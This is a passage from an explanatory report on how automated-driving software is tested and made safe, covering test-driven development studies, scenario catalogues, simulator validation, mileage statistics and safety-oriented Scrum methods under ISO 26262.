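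*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) looked for links between how developers worked and the share of acceptance tests that passed. It used 82 observations of 39 professionals at two companies, recorded during five-day training courses. For each observation, the study measured the typical length of a cycle, how steady the cycles were, how often the test came first, and how much effort went into refactoring.

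Whether developers wrote tests before or after the code had no important influence. Shorter cycles were associated with better quality. The statistical model predicts that cutting the cycle from about 50 minutes to 8 raises the quality score by about 14 points out of 100. Cutting it below the usually recommended five to ten minutes brought little further improvement. Cycles of more consistent length were also associated with better quality, though this result was less certain. More refactoring was associated with lower quality, possibly because developers added untested new code while refactoring.

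The model explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in quality, so skill and other factors mattered far more. Participants also chose their own cycle length, and better programmers may work in smaller steps. On average, participants wrote the test first in only a third of their cycles, so the study provides little evidence about people who always do.

Few developers seem to practise strict test-driven development (TDD). Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?*, cite a study that followed 2,443 developers for two and a half years. Only 2.2 per cent of the sessions in which they ran tests contained strict TDD. The researchers also criticise TDD experiments for using beginners and for starting with empty projects instead of existing code, which makes up most of a car's software.

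Safety work depends on the quality of the tests as well as the quality of the program, and the results for TDD are somewhat better for tests. Ghafari and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 professionals used TDD and iterative test-last development. The TDD tests had higher branch coverage and caught more of the errors that the researchers had planted in the code, but they covered fewer of the program's methods. *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Caivano and colleagues, 2018) found that TDD had no significant effect on quality or productivity over five months, but the participants who used it wrote significantly more tests.

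More tests also mean more maintenance. Ghafari and colleagues describe a financial system that researchers followed for eight years, in which the tests grew much faster than the program. A carmaker would therefore have to remove tests that no longer check anything useful.

None of these experiments involved driving software, and they left out what may be the main benefit of writing tests first in a safety project, which is finding gaps in the requirements. The developer of the brake function, for example, discovered while writing tests that the requirement did not cover invalid readings. Participants in the 2016 study by Fucci and colleagues received complete requirements that did not change during the task, so the study could not measure how much work such a discovery saves.

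Recent research has turned to language models that write code to pass given tests. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes experiments that vary one element at a time, such as whether the tests exist before the code, whether anyone has to see them fail, and whether the programmer gets the results. The same design would be useful for studying human developers. For now, a carmaker has good reason to require small steps and tests derived from requirements, but little reason to reject a unit test written shortly after the code.

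## What can be tested first when behaviour is learned and traffic is open-ended?

Teams can write tests first even when software learns its behaviour from data, but testing a single case with one right answer is no longer much use. For a network that recognises vehicles, developers can collect and label test images before they train it. For driving behaviour, they can describe a range of traffic situations and set a pass rate and a safety margin. Such tests find many faults before a car reaches the road, but they can't include every traffic situation, and a carmaker can't drive enough test miles for each release to make up for the gaps.

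### What a passing unit test leaves out

The emergency braking function needed only six tests because its code had three simple conditions. A developer who has tested it on both sides of the 2.5-second limit can be fairly confident about other values. A neural network has no such limits to test. It calculates its output from a huge number of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. A network that recognises a motorcycle in one photograph may still miss the same motorcycle when the sun is lower.

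Structural coverage doesn't help much in testing learned behaviour. Most neural networks perform the same operations on every image, so one photograph of an empty road can give full statement coverage.

A car that recognises everything around it may still meet a situation that nobody planned for. Nouri and colleagues describe an accident in which a robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian. Investigators blamed neither a hardware nor a software failure. The car had detected both the pedestrian and the vehicle next to it, so a unit test of the detector would have passed. However, the car responded poorly to the incident unfolding nearby, and its picture of the scene after the crash was wrong.

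Some systems use a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. This "end-to-end" design combines perception, planning and control in one module, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*. Testers then have no intermediate list of detected vehicles to check, so they have to judge the driving itself.

### Data sets as specifications

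Developers teach a network to recognise a motorcycle by showing it labelled examples, because nobody can write a rule that defines a motorcycle in terms of pixels. The examples therefore largely serve as the requirement. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide from 11 companies including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, treats the choice of data as part of specifying a network.

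A team can prepare the test before training the network. If the network must detect motorcycles up to 80 metres away, the team first decides which distances, weather, light and types of motorcycle matter. For each combination, it then collects and labels images and sets a pass rate. It keeps these images out of the training data.

One overall pass rate isn't enough, because it can hide poor performance in specific conditions. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 motorcycles, 200 of them at night in the rain. If the network misses 100 of those 200 and 100 of the others, it detects 98 per cent overall but only half of the motorcycles on rainy nights.

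The number of images can also overstate how much has been tested. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 pictures of the same motorcycle in 100 seconds, which is closer to one test than to 3,000. Labelling mistakes can also inflate the network's score. If the people labelling the images overlook motorcycles half hidden behind lorries, the network is marked correct when it overlooks them too.

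The team should run the test set on the version of the network that goes into the car. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One said that networks can behave differently after engineers convert and compress them for the car's smaller computer.

### From a sentence to a test case

To specify driving behaviour, engineers use scenario-based testing, which develops a description of a traffic situation into many individual tests. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, explain the three usual levels of detail. For a vehicle that cuts in on a motorway, they could look like this:

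1. A functional scenario describes the situation in words: "A slower vehicle moves into the car's lane a short distance ahead."
2. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a gap of 10 to 80 metres.
3. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, such as a gap of 40 metres.

In *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021) describe a test case as a concrete scenario with criteria for judging the result. They also match levels of scenario detail to the V-model, so that engineers write functional scenarios in words during the concept phase and add detail as development proceeds. The product owner and safety engineers can therefore agree on a functional scenario before anyone has chosen a sensor. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar, 2026) links scenarios to the hazards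 and safety goals in the HARA, so testers can see which scenarios to revisit when a goal changes.

To find the parameters, engineers can go through a model with five layers: the road itself, its signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, the moving objects, and the weather and light. An invented logical scenario for the cut-in might use these values:

| Parameter | Range | Number of values |
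|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 6 |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 10 to 50 km/h, in steps of 10 | 5 |
| Gap at the cut-in | 10 to 80 m, in steps of 5 | 15 |
| Sideways speed of the other vehicle | 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s | 3 |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | 2 |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | 3 |

This gives 6 × 5 × 15 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 8,100 concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they would take one computer about 68 hours in real time.

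The number of possible test cases grows quickly as parameters are added. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation by Amersbach that arrived at 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of scenarios. A method for reducing them still left 120 million. Running those at 30 seconds each would take 1,000 computers six weeks.

### A cut-in test written before the function

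Take one concrete scenario. The car is travelling at 130 km/h on a dry road when a lorry at 80 km/h cuts in 40 metres ahead. The car is closing at 13.9 metres per second. If it reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *a*, the smallest gap is

40 − 13.9*t* − 13.9² / 2*a*.

| Reaction time | Braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 17 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 0.9 m |
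| 2.0 s | 6 m/s² | None: the car hits the lorry |

A test that expected one particular braking force would reject good driving. A test that only looked for collisions would accept a gap of 90 centimetres at motorway speed. The team could instead set two criteria for cut-ins on dry roads:

- The car must not hit the other vehicle in any run where UN Regulation 157 requires it to avoid a collision.
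- In at least 90 per cent of those runs, the gap must never fall below five metres.

The second limit can't be 100 per cent because even a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² would end up closer than five metres in about 4 per cent of these runs. Wet roads need separate limits because the car can't brake as hard.

Writing the criteria reveals a problem before the team has trained anything. If a vehicle that is 40 km/h slower cuts in 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.35 seconds. This is above the regulation's threshold of 1.28 seconds for that speed difference, so the car must avoid the collision. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15.8 metres and hits the other vehicle at about 11 km/h, so half a second is too slow.

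As in TDD, the test should fail at first. A placeholder program that holds its speed hits the slower vehicle in every run. The pass rate rises as training proceeds, but a new version might correct 40 failures and introduce 10 others, so the team needs to compare versions scenario by scenario.

### What a pass rate proves

Running all 8,100 combinations shows how the car handles those values. To say something about the values in between, testers can draw concrete scenarios at random from the ranges. Suppose the car collides with probability *p* in each run. The chance of *n* runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

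*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a collision per run is 1 per cent after 300 runs without a collision, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

The bound is valid only for the mix of scenarios that testers drew from. If they choose cut-in gaps evenly between 10 and 80 metres, close cut-ins will be much more common in the test than on most roads. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines a probability of failure per scenario that accounts for how often each scenario occurs in the ODD. A company needs good traffic data to calculate it, and may have none for the rarest situations.

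Engineers also need to justify the pass rate they choose. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules for automated vehicles use human driving as the baseline. But Nouri and colleagues point out that "fewer crashes than human drivers" does not specify how many fewer, or which drivers.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. The company uses human crash data, its own test drives and experts' knowledge to collect scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. It then runs each candidate release through them, mostly in simulation. The software must do at least as well as the model driver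 in each group of scenarios, though not in every scenario. Grouping them, for instance by the type of conflict and the other road user, prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists.

The model driver is a demanding standard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. However, this is Waymo's own account, and the company chose the scenarios, groups and model. Testing each candidate took several weeks, longer than most sprints.

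### Gaps in the catalogue

A scenario catalogue contains only what somebody recorded or imagined, so engineers compare it with the ODD to look for combinations of road, weather and traffic that have no tests. They can also require every pair of values to occur together at least once. For the cut-in, this takes at least 90 runs instead of 8,100, because there are 15 gaps and six speeds to combine. But if the car fails only at dusk, on a wet road and with a gap of 20 metres, the 90 runs may easily miss it.

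A company also can't tell from full coverage how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues explain that coverage measures which scenarios testers have tried, while risk depends on how often the untested ones occur and how the car handles them. They cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. A team could correct many such faults and hardly make the car safer.

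Companies keep adding road data and generated scenarios to their catalogues. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no established way to tell when a catalogue was complete or realistic enough. One warned that software that searches for critical scenarios can produce situations unlike real driving. The study had only nine interviewees, most of them contacts of the researchers, so it can't show how common each problem is, but probably few other companies have solved the problem of judging when a catalogue is good enough.

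### Tuning to the test

Writing tests first has a drawback for learned behaviour, because developers who know the tests can tune the software to them, even unintentionally. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which would pass 95 per cent of all possible cut-ins, and tests them on the same 200 scenarios. If their failures are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 97.5 per cent by luck. If the team releases that version, its pass rate on the road will still be 95 per cent.

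The usual remedy is to give developers only part of the scenario catalogue and have independent testers keep the rest for release candidates. Near-copies of a situation must stay in the same part, or the held-out scenarios will be too similar to the ones developers have used.

*Safe2Drive* (2026) shows that unfamiliar scenarios can reveal dangerous behaviour hidden by a good average on a familiar benchmark. It tested two published end-to-end driving models, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 new scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 15 with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users hidden from view, and 10 with pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. LEAD got 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27 on the paper's own safety score, presumably out of 100. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and both models came from research, so the scores are weak evidence about cars on sale.

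Held-out scenarios become less useful over time, because developers learn something about the hidden set each time testers report a failure. Testers therefore have to move the scenarios they have revealed into the regression tests and find new ones. Also, any scenario that nobody at the company has thought of, such as a horse on the motorway, will be missing from both parts of the catalogue.

### When the simulator is wrong

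A simulator that makes driving too easy gives false confidence, and one that makes it too hard sends engineers after faults that don't exist. Both happened in an experiment with a small model car on indoor tracks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested an end-to-end system that used a camera and a modular one that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They ran the same tests in four ways and counted the failures, meaning runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

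| Driving system and test | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The failures therefore came from perception, which the CarOLO simulator left out. There were few runs, and driving a model car indoors is very different from driving on a motorway, but the method would also work for full-size cars.

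*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a full-size car on a test track. In eight runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car behaved unsafely five times and once hit the test pedestrian. Simulation was therefore good at finding dangerous situations, but less good at measuring distances. In one scenario the smallest gap was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track, so the car would have passed a five-metre limit in simulation but failed it on the track. In another, the gap varied between 3 and 14 metres between track runs.

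To validate a simulator, engineers repeat a sample of its scenarios on a track and compare the results. If 60 randomly chosen scenarios all have the same pass-or-fail result in both, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is 3/60, or 5 per cent. Engineers can also adjust the pass limits to allow for simulator error. If simulated gaps are sometimes four metres too large, the team can require nine metres in simulation to be reasonably sure of five on the road.

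A simulator can be validated only for a particular purpose. Steimle and colleagues prefer the term "sufficiently valid", since a simple model of the car's movement may be good enough for one test and too crude for another. A simulator validated on dry roads may be badly wrong about snow. The most dangerous scenarios are also the hardest to repeat with a real car, which makes it difficult to check the simulator's results for them.

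*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that 132 compared simulation directly with reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data quality together with driving behaviour. More realistic camera images are useful, but testers need to know whether the car passes the same tests in simulation and in reality.

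### Running new software silently

In shadow mode, a new version of the software runs in a car without controlling it. It receives the same sensor data as the version in charge, or data from the same road the human driver sees, and records what it would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general textbook on software that learns by trial and error, puts shadow mode after simulation and before a limited release.

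For the cut-in function, the car could record every moment when the new version would have braked much earlier or later than the car did. Engineers examine these disagreements and turn the interesting ones into new scenarios, which fills gaps nobody had thought of. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tried this with software updates for robot-like agents, not cars. Shadow running revealed an average of 17 cases of behaviour drifting from policy and 8 of unstable retries per repetition of the experiment, which isolated tests had missed.

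If 100,000 customer cars each drive 30 miles a day this way, they produce 3 million miles of shadow data daily. At one disagreement per 1,000 miles, engineers would receive 3,000 cases a day and need software to sort them. A disagreement may also reflect the human driver's mistake, such as braking too late, rather than the new version's.

The more serious limit is that the new software's decisions are never carried out. If it would have changed lanes to avoid the lorry, the recording still shows only the car braking in its lane and the vehicles behind reacting to that. Engineers have to simulate everything after the first real disagreement between the new software and the software that is steering, so the results are subject to the simulator's weaknesses. Shadow mode is therefore good for testing what the car perceives but gives much weaker evidence about how it drives. It also requires spare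 computing power, and the shadow software must not delay the software that is steering.

### Why each release can't earn its own miles

Driving on public roads avoids the problems of catalogues and simulators, but serious accidents are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula as before, with miles in place of runs, a company that wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse needs

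3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. To do it within a month for a monthly release, the company would need about 15,000 cars.

Even a very safe car could fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver has only a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death. For a car twice as safe the chance is 22 per cent, and for one ten times as safe it is 74 per cent. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the company would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars, to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent.

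Less severe events are easier to measure because they are more frequent. Police and other records gave 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The 100 cars could drive that in about 65 days. But a low rate of minor injuries doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, since a car might be excellent in slow traffic but occasionally fail to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway.

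### When earlier miles still count

Schütt and colleagues take the strict view that any change means repeating all distance-based testing, so each new version would have to start again from zero miles. The formula does assume a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons this assumption may be wrong, although they consider it a useful approximation in some cases.

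Old miles remain good evidence if the change can't affect how the car drives, as with a new colour on the display. They can also count in part if engineers can show where the change has an effect. Suppose a company's cars have driven 550 million miles outside tunnels without a death, and an update changes only their behaviour in tunnels, where they do 1 per cent of their driving. The old miles limit the death rate outside tunnels to 3/550 million, or about 0.55 per 100 million miles. To stay within 1.09 overall, tunnels may add another 0.55 or so. Because they make up only a hundredth of the driving, the rate inside them may be as high as 55 per 100 million miles. Showing that takes

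3 / (55 / 100,000,000) ≈ 5.5 million miles

in tunnels, instead of 275 million miles everywhere. Combining two 95 per cent bounds gives somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence in the total, and a rate of 55 may be unacceptable for tunnels in any case.

Retesting only the situations a change was meant for works when the change is a separate piece of code that runs only in tunnels. But if the team retrains a network with more pictures of tunnels, the new weights apply on every road, and the car may behave differently on an open motorway at dusk. Engineers can run both versions on old recordings and count how often their decisions differ. Rare differences are encouraging, but they may occur in exactly the situations that cause accidents. The problem is worse for an end-to-end system, because a single retraining can change everything from recognising a lorry to steering around it.

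Companies therefore tend to release new versions gradually. One practitioner told Song and colleagues about release phases with mileage targets. Companies can use such a phase to stop a bad release early, but they can detect only large differences. After a million miles without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is still 300 per 100 million miles, about four times the rate for human drivers.

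## How can Scrum teams do safety work within short iterations?

Scrum teams can do most of their safety work inside the sprint. They put safety requirements in the backlog, count a story as finished only after its reviews and safety analysis, and work with a safety engineer throughout. However, the first hazard analysis has to come before the first sprint, tests in a real car have to wait until the car is available, and people outside the team have to judge the result. Researchers and companies have described several ways to organise this, but there is little evidence that these methods work, and little of it comes from carmakers.

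### SafeScrum

The most detailed proposal is SafeScrum, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. According to SINTEF's *SafeScrum*, the idea came from a 2011 meeting between safety experts and an agile expert. They designed the method for a safety system that needed certification under IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The automotive standard ISO 26262 is derived from IEC 61508 (*Safety standards and Scrum*, 2013), so much of the method should carry over to cars.

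In SafeScrum, the concept, the hazard analysis and the overall safety requirements come before the sprints. For the sprints themselves, Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, describe how to adapt 31 agile practices. These four change a team's routine the most:

- The team keeps safety requirements in a separate backlog, or tags them in a shared one. The safety manager helps to set priorities, so the product owner can't quietly postpone safety work.
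- Safety requirements become safety stories, which follow a template: "To keep <function> safe, the system must <achieve or avoid something>." Each story has a link to the analysis that led to it.
- At the daily meeting, developers usually say what they did yesterday, what they will do today and what is in their way. SafeScrum has a fourth question, about whether the finished work affects safety. If it does, the people who understand the problem stay behind to solve it. If they can't, they ask a safety expert and then the assessor. Someone also has to follow up "I don't know".
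- Developers and independent testers meet to decide which tests each group will write and run.

Other safety work, such as updating the list of known hazards, analysing risks and validating safety, happens in parallel with the programming. SafeScrum calls this "alongside engineering". Steghöfer and colleagues point out that developers can do this work themselves, and that they remain responsible for safety even if outsiders help. SafeScrum also has a quality assurer inside the team, a role added after an industrial project in which Scrum's own quality checks were not enough to satisfy the standard.

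SafeScrum teams can't release as often as other Scrum teams. Myklebust and colleagues expect a few sprints to pass before the team integrates its work into a testable system, because the safety case and the assessor also have to keep up. SINTEF found that some manufacturers finished the safety case up to six months, or 13 two-week sprints, after writing the last code.

SafeScrum can also be too heavy for a small company. Van der Veen counted twelve roles in it and reduced them to a Scrum master, a product owner, a safety engineer, the rest of the team and an external assessor. A very small company tried this version for two sprints on a low-risk project, and the results looked promising.

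### R-Scrum and S-Scrum

R-Scrum describes how one company already worked. In *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments*, Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues studied QUMAS, an Irish company that makes document and compliance software for the life sciences industry. QUMAS had replaced a sequential process with three-week sprints.

Each finished task at QUMAS goes through a "dev check", in which colleagues confirm that the design page is up to date, the code follows the coding standard and the unit tests have run. Within three days of the end of a sprint, quality assurance staff from outside the development team audit all of it, which typically takes half a day. They record any problem and its root cause in a non-conformance report, and the correction goes into the backlog. Before a release, the team runs a "hardening sprint" to finish remaining work such as user documentation. Quality assurance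 will not approve a release that has open issues.

Under the old process, QUMAS audited releases about once a year. With three-week sprints, it does about 17 audits a year, so it should find a missing review or trace link within a month.

*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) describes S-Scrum, which includes hazard analysis in every sprint. It uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the control-loop method described earlier. Wang and colleagues chose STPA because older methods such as fault tree analysis start from a complete design, which an agile team doesn't have. STPA can start from a rough architecture and be extended as the architecture develops. For lane centring, analysts could begin with the loop that steers the car. When the team adds a camera that watches the driver, the analysts would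 add a second loop and ask what happens if the request to take over comes too late.

A team could combine the three methods by using SafeScrum's daily routine, having its sprints audited as QUMAS does, and repeating the hazard analysis as in S-Scrum.

### The ZVEI guide

The 2021 guide from ZVEI, the German industry association, applies Scrum directly to ISO 26262. Seven companies took part, including Bosch, Hella and Elektrobit. ZVEI recommends it only for organisations that already have a working safety process and quality management at about level 2 of Automotive SPICE, where projects plan and track their work. A company with neither would have to learn agile and safety work at the same time.

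The team tags each safety-related item in the backlog with its ASIL and adds safety activities to the definition of done. A story with working code is therefore unfinished until someone has updated the failure analysis. User stories are too rough to serve as safety requirements, so the team must write detailed requirements and link them to code and tests by the end of the sprint. Developers include this work in their estimates. After each sprint, they tell the safety manager and the product owner which safety objectives they have met.

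The safety manager plans the safety activities and tracks their progress. In a small project, the product owner, the Scrum master or a developer can do this part-time. A larger team has a full-time safety manager, who can also support several teams if each has its own safety expertise. Giving the job to the product owner seems the riskiest choice, because the product owner is under the most pressure to deliver features and would also have to hold features back for safety reasons.

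A team can spread safety work over several sprints by using maturity levels, which define how complete the software and its evidence must be for each use. The team can postpone some safety requirements as long as nobody uses the resulting software for anything that depends on them. ZVEI does not allow early sprints to produce software for use in a vehicle.

Refactoring also needs more care than usual. ZVEI says it should be a deliberate, documented decision based on an analysis of the effect on safety, and should not be done if there is no time to test the result properly. Developers who practise test-driven development refactor every few minutes, too often to make a formal decision each time. A sensible compromise is to let them refactor freely until the code has passed its review, and to require a documented decision after that.

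The guide does not cover functions that learn from data, although ZVEI acknowledges that they make up a large and growing part of development. A team that trains a neural network would therefore have to work out its own definition of done.

### One safety requirement in a two-week sprint

In a hypothetical car, lane-centring software sends the steering a new path every 50 milliseconds. If the software freezes just as a motorway bend begins, the car goes straight on. A backup controller can take over, but it has to do so quickly.

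Suppose the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². If the backup takes over after *T* seconds, the car has drifted ½ × 2 × *T*² = *T*² metres and is moving sideways at 2*T* metres per second. If the backup then steers 2 m/s² harder than the bend requires, the car drifts another (2*T*)² / (2 × 2) = *T*² metres before it stops moving outwards. The total is

2*T*² metres.

The wheels are 0.8 metres from the lane marking, so *T* must be less than 0.63 seconds. The safety engineers choose 0.4 seconds, which limits the drift to 0.32 metres. They allow 0.1 seconds to detect the fault and 0.3 seconds for the backup to take over. The safety story reads: "To keep lane centring safe, the system must put the backup in control within 0.4 seconds of the last valid path."

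The sprint could go like this:

1. A week before it starts, the product owner, the safety manager and a tester discuss the story. They tag it ASIL D, link it to the hazard of steering too little and write an acceptance test: "Given that the car is entering a bend, when the path software freezes, then the backup steers within 0.4 seconds."
2. On day 1, the team takes the story into the sprint. Its estimate includes the reviews and fault tests.
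3. From day 2 to day 4, developers write unit tests and code for a monitor that raises the alarm after two missed paths.
4. At the daily meeting on day 5, a developer answers the fourth question with a worry. The monitor and the path software use the same clock, so if the clock stops, the monitor stops too. Three people stay behind and decide to use a separate hardware timer. This changes the design, so they do an impact analysis and update the failure analysis.
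5. On days 6 and 7, an independent tester makes the software fail in different ways on a test bench. In one trial, the frozen software keeps sending the same old path. The monitor sees messages arriving on time and does nothing.
6. On day 8, developers add a test for this case and a counter that shows whether each path is new. The tester repeats the trials, and the backup takes over within 0.38 seconds.
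7. On day 9, a colleague who didn't write the code reviews it, and the safety manager checks the updated analysis.
8. On day 10, the team demonstrates the result and goes through the definition of done.

The developers had assumed that frozen software would send no output and based their unit tests on that assumption, so it was the tester who found the repeated path.

After this sprint, the story is finished for the test bench, but the software is not ready for a car. The team might define its maturity levels like this:

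| Permitted use | Evidence needed for this requirement |
|---|---|
| Test bench | Unit tests, fault tests with a simulated backup, and code review |
| Test track with a trained driver | The same fault tests with the real backup controller and steering |
| Public road with a trained driver | Tests in real bends on a track, and a reviewed safety analysis |
| Customers' cars | Evidence for all safety requirements, and an independent assessment |

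If the real backup controller arrives three months later, the team can work on other stories in the meantime, but it has to put the remaining tests into the backlog or it may forget them.

### Which checks must be independent

Any member of a Scrum team may do any task, which can conflict with safety rules. Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018) report in *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* that many safety standards forbid the same person from creating and reviewing a work product. A team can meet this requirement by recording who wrote what and having someone else review it.

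ISO 26262 requires more independence for confirmation measures, which are reviews of key work products, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the product has achieved functional safety. How independent the assessor must be depends on the ASIL. At ASIL C, the assessor must come from a different team with a different manager. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent, in management, resources and release authority, from the department responsible for the product. The reviewer of the HARA must be this independent at every ASIL, presumably because a mistake in the HARA could make every later check too lenient.

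| Check at ASIL D | Who can do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A team member who did not write the code | In each sprint |
| Independent tests in SafeScrum | Testers outside the development team | During sprints and after the last one |
| Review of the HARA | Someone from another department or company | Before the sprints depend on it, and after changes |
| Safety assessment | Someone from another department or company | Step by step, with a final judgement before release |

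ZVEI says the safety manager may belong to the team but can't then also be the independent assessor. In pair programming, one programmer types while the other checks each line, and they swap roles often. ZVEI says this can reduce or replace reviews during development, but both programmers helped write the code and may share a misunderstanding. Part 6 of ISO 26262 recommends pair programming at every ASIL but highly recommends formal inspection from ASIL B upwards, so a team working on steering should probably do both.

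R-Scrum has a separate quality assurance role because regulations require it to be independent of the developers, according to the University of Limerick's *Scaling Agile Methods*. At QUMAS, the quality assurance auditors still attend sprint reviews and retrospectives, so they know the project well. Myklebust and colleagues think a shared office helps the sprint team talk to the safety engineers, but that people in independent roles should keep some distance.

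Assessors can join early without losing their independence. ZVEI suggests asking for their first feedback once the company has defined its agile safety process, especially if this is its first such project. Short iterations make early feedback more useful because each one uses the whole process. In a sequential project, an assessor who visits during programming can judge the later validation only from the plans. After one complete sprint, the assessor can examine a requirement together with its code, tests and review.

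An early conversation with the assessor can also clear up simple misunderstandings. Myklebust and colleagues found that some assessors took "unit testing" to mean testing a whole functional unit, while developers meant testing a small piece of code. An assessor can tell the team whether a certain kind of evidence would be enough, but an assessor who also told them how to design the backup controller would later have to judge their own advice.

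### How strong is the evidence?

The S-Scrum study is the only one of these that counted hazards and safety requirements in each sprint. Fourteen students at the University of Stuttgart developed a smart home system with a coffee machine, a smoke alarm and automatic parking. They used ordinary Scrum for five three-week sprints and then switched to S-Scrum. In sprint 6, the safety analysis found 6 software hazards and led to 15 safety requirements. The team dealt with 3 of the hazards and completed 14 of the requirements. In sprint 7, it dealt with 6 of 10 hazards and completed 23 of 24 requirements. Hazards remained at the end of both sprints, which is a good reason to limit how people may use each version.

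Thirteen students then compared S-Scrum with ordinary Scrum on 15 aspects of agility. S-Scrum scored slightly worse on most of them and clearly worse on the timing of planning. Interviews revealed three reasons: safety requirements arrived too late to influence the design, some developers thought features mattered more, and the safety expert worked in another room at different hours.

In the second stage, Wang and colleagues put one safety expert inside the team and kept another outside it. They also added a weekly safety meeting and a planning meeting a week before each sprint. Most agility scores stayed good, although the score for technical design fell slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety improved, because the number of hazards and safety requirements handled had risen by sprint 11. This is weak evidence, since the counts partly depend on how often somebody looked for hazards.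 The team found fewer safety requirements in sprint 10 than in sprint 7, probably because it ran the analysis once instead of twice.

The evidence for the other methods is different in kind:

- QUMAS reports that audits by customers and other outsiders, which used to take two days, now take less than one. Fitzgerald and colleagues based their study on six workshops over 15 months, and two of the four authors worked at the company. Steghöfer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested R-Scrum anywhere else. A fault in document software also can't steer a car off the road.
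- SafeScrum has the most industrial experience. *Scrum and IEC 60880* (2013) reports that Autronica, a Norwegian maker of fire safety systems, and the airport operator Avinor were already using Scrum for safety-critical software. Steghöfer and colleagues cite several case studies of SafeScrum and consider its effectiveness demonstrated. SINTEF adds that certification bodies said in 2015 that they would accept the approach. This shows that it is possible to certify software developed in sprints, but not that the software has fewer dangerous faults.
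- Kasauli and colleagues searched for research on agile development of safety-critical systems up to 2017. They got 1,986 results and kept 34 papers. The most common benefits, lower costs and better involvement of customers and other interested parties, each appeared in only five papers. Nine papers described problems with documentation, and nine described problems with planning ahead. Experts from six Swedish companies saw the greatest need for tools and other infrastructure that would outlast a single project, a subject that few of the papers covered.
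- For large companies, the main evidence is the small focus group described earlier, which Steghöfer and colleagues held with three experts.

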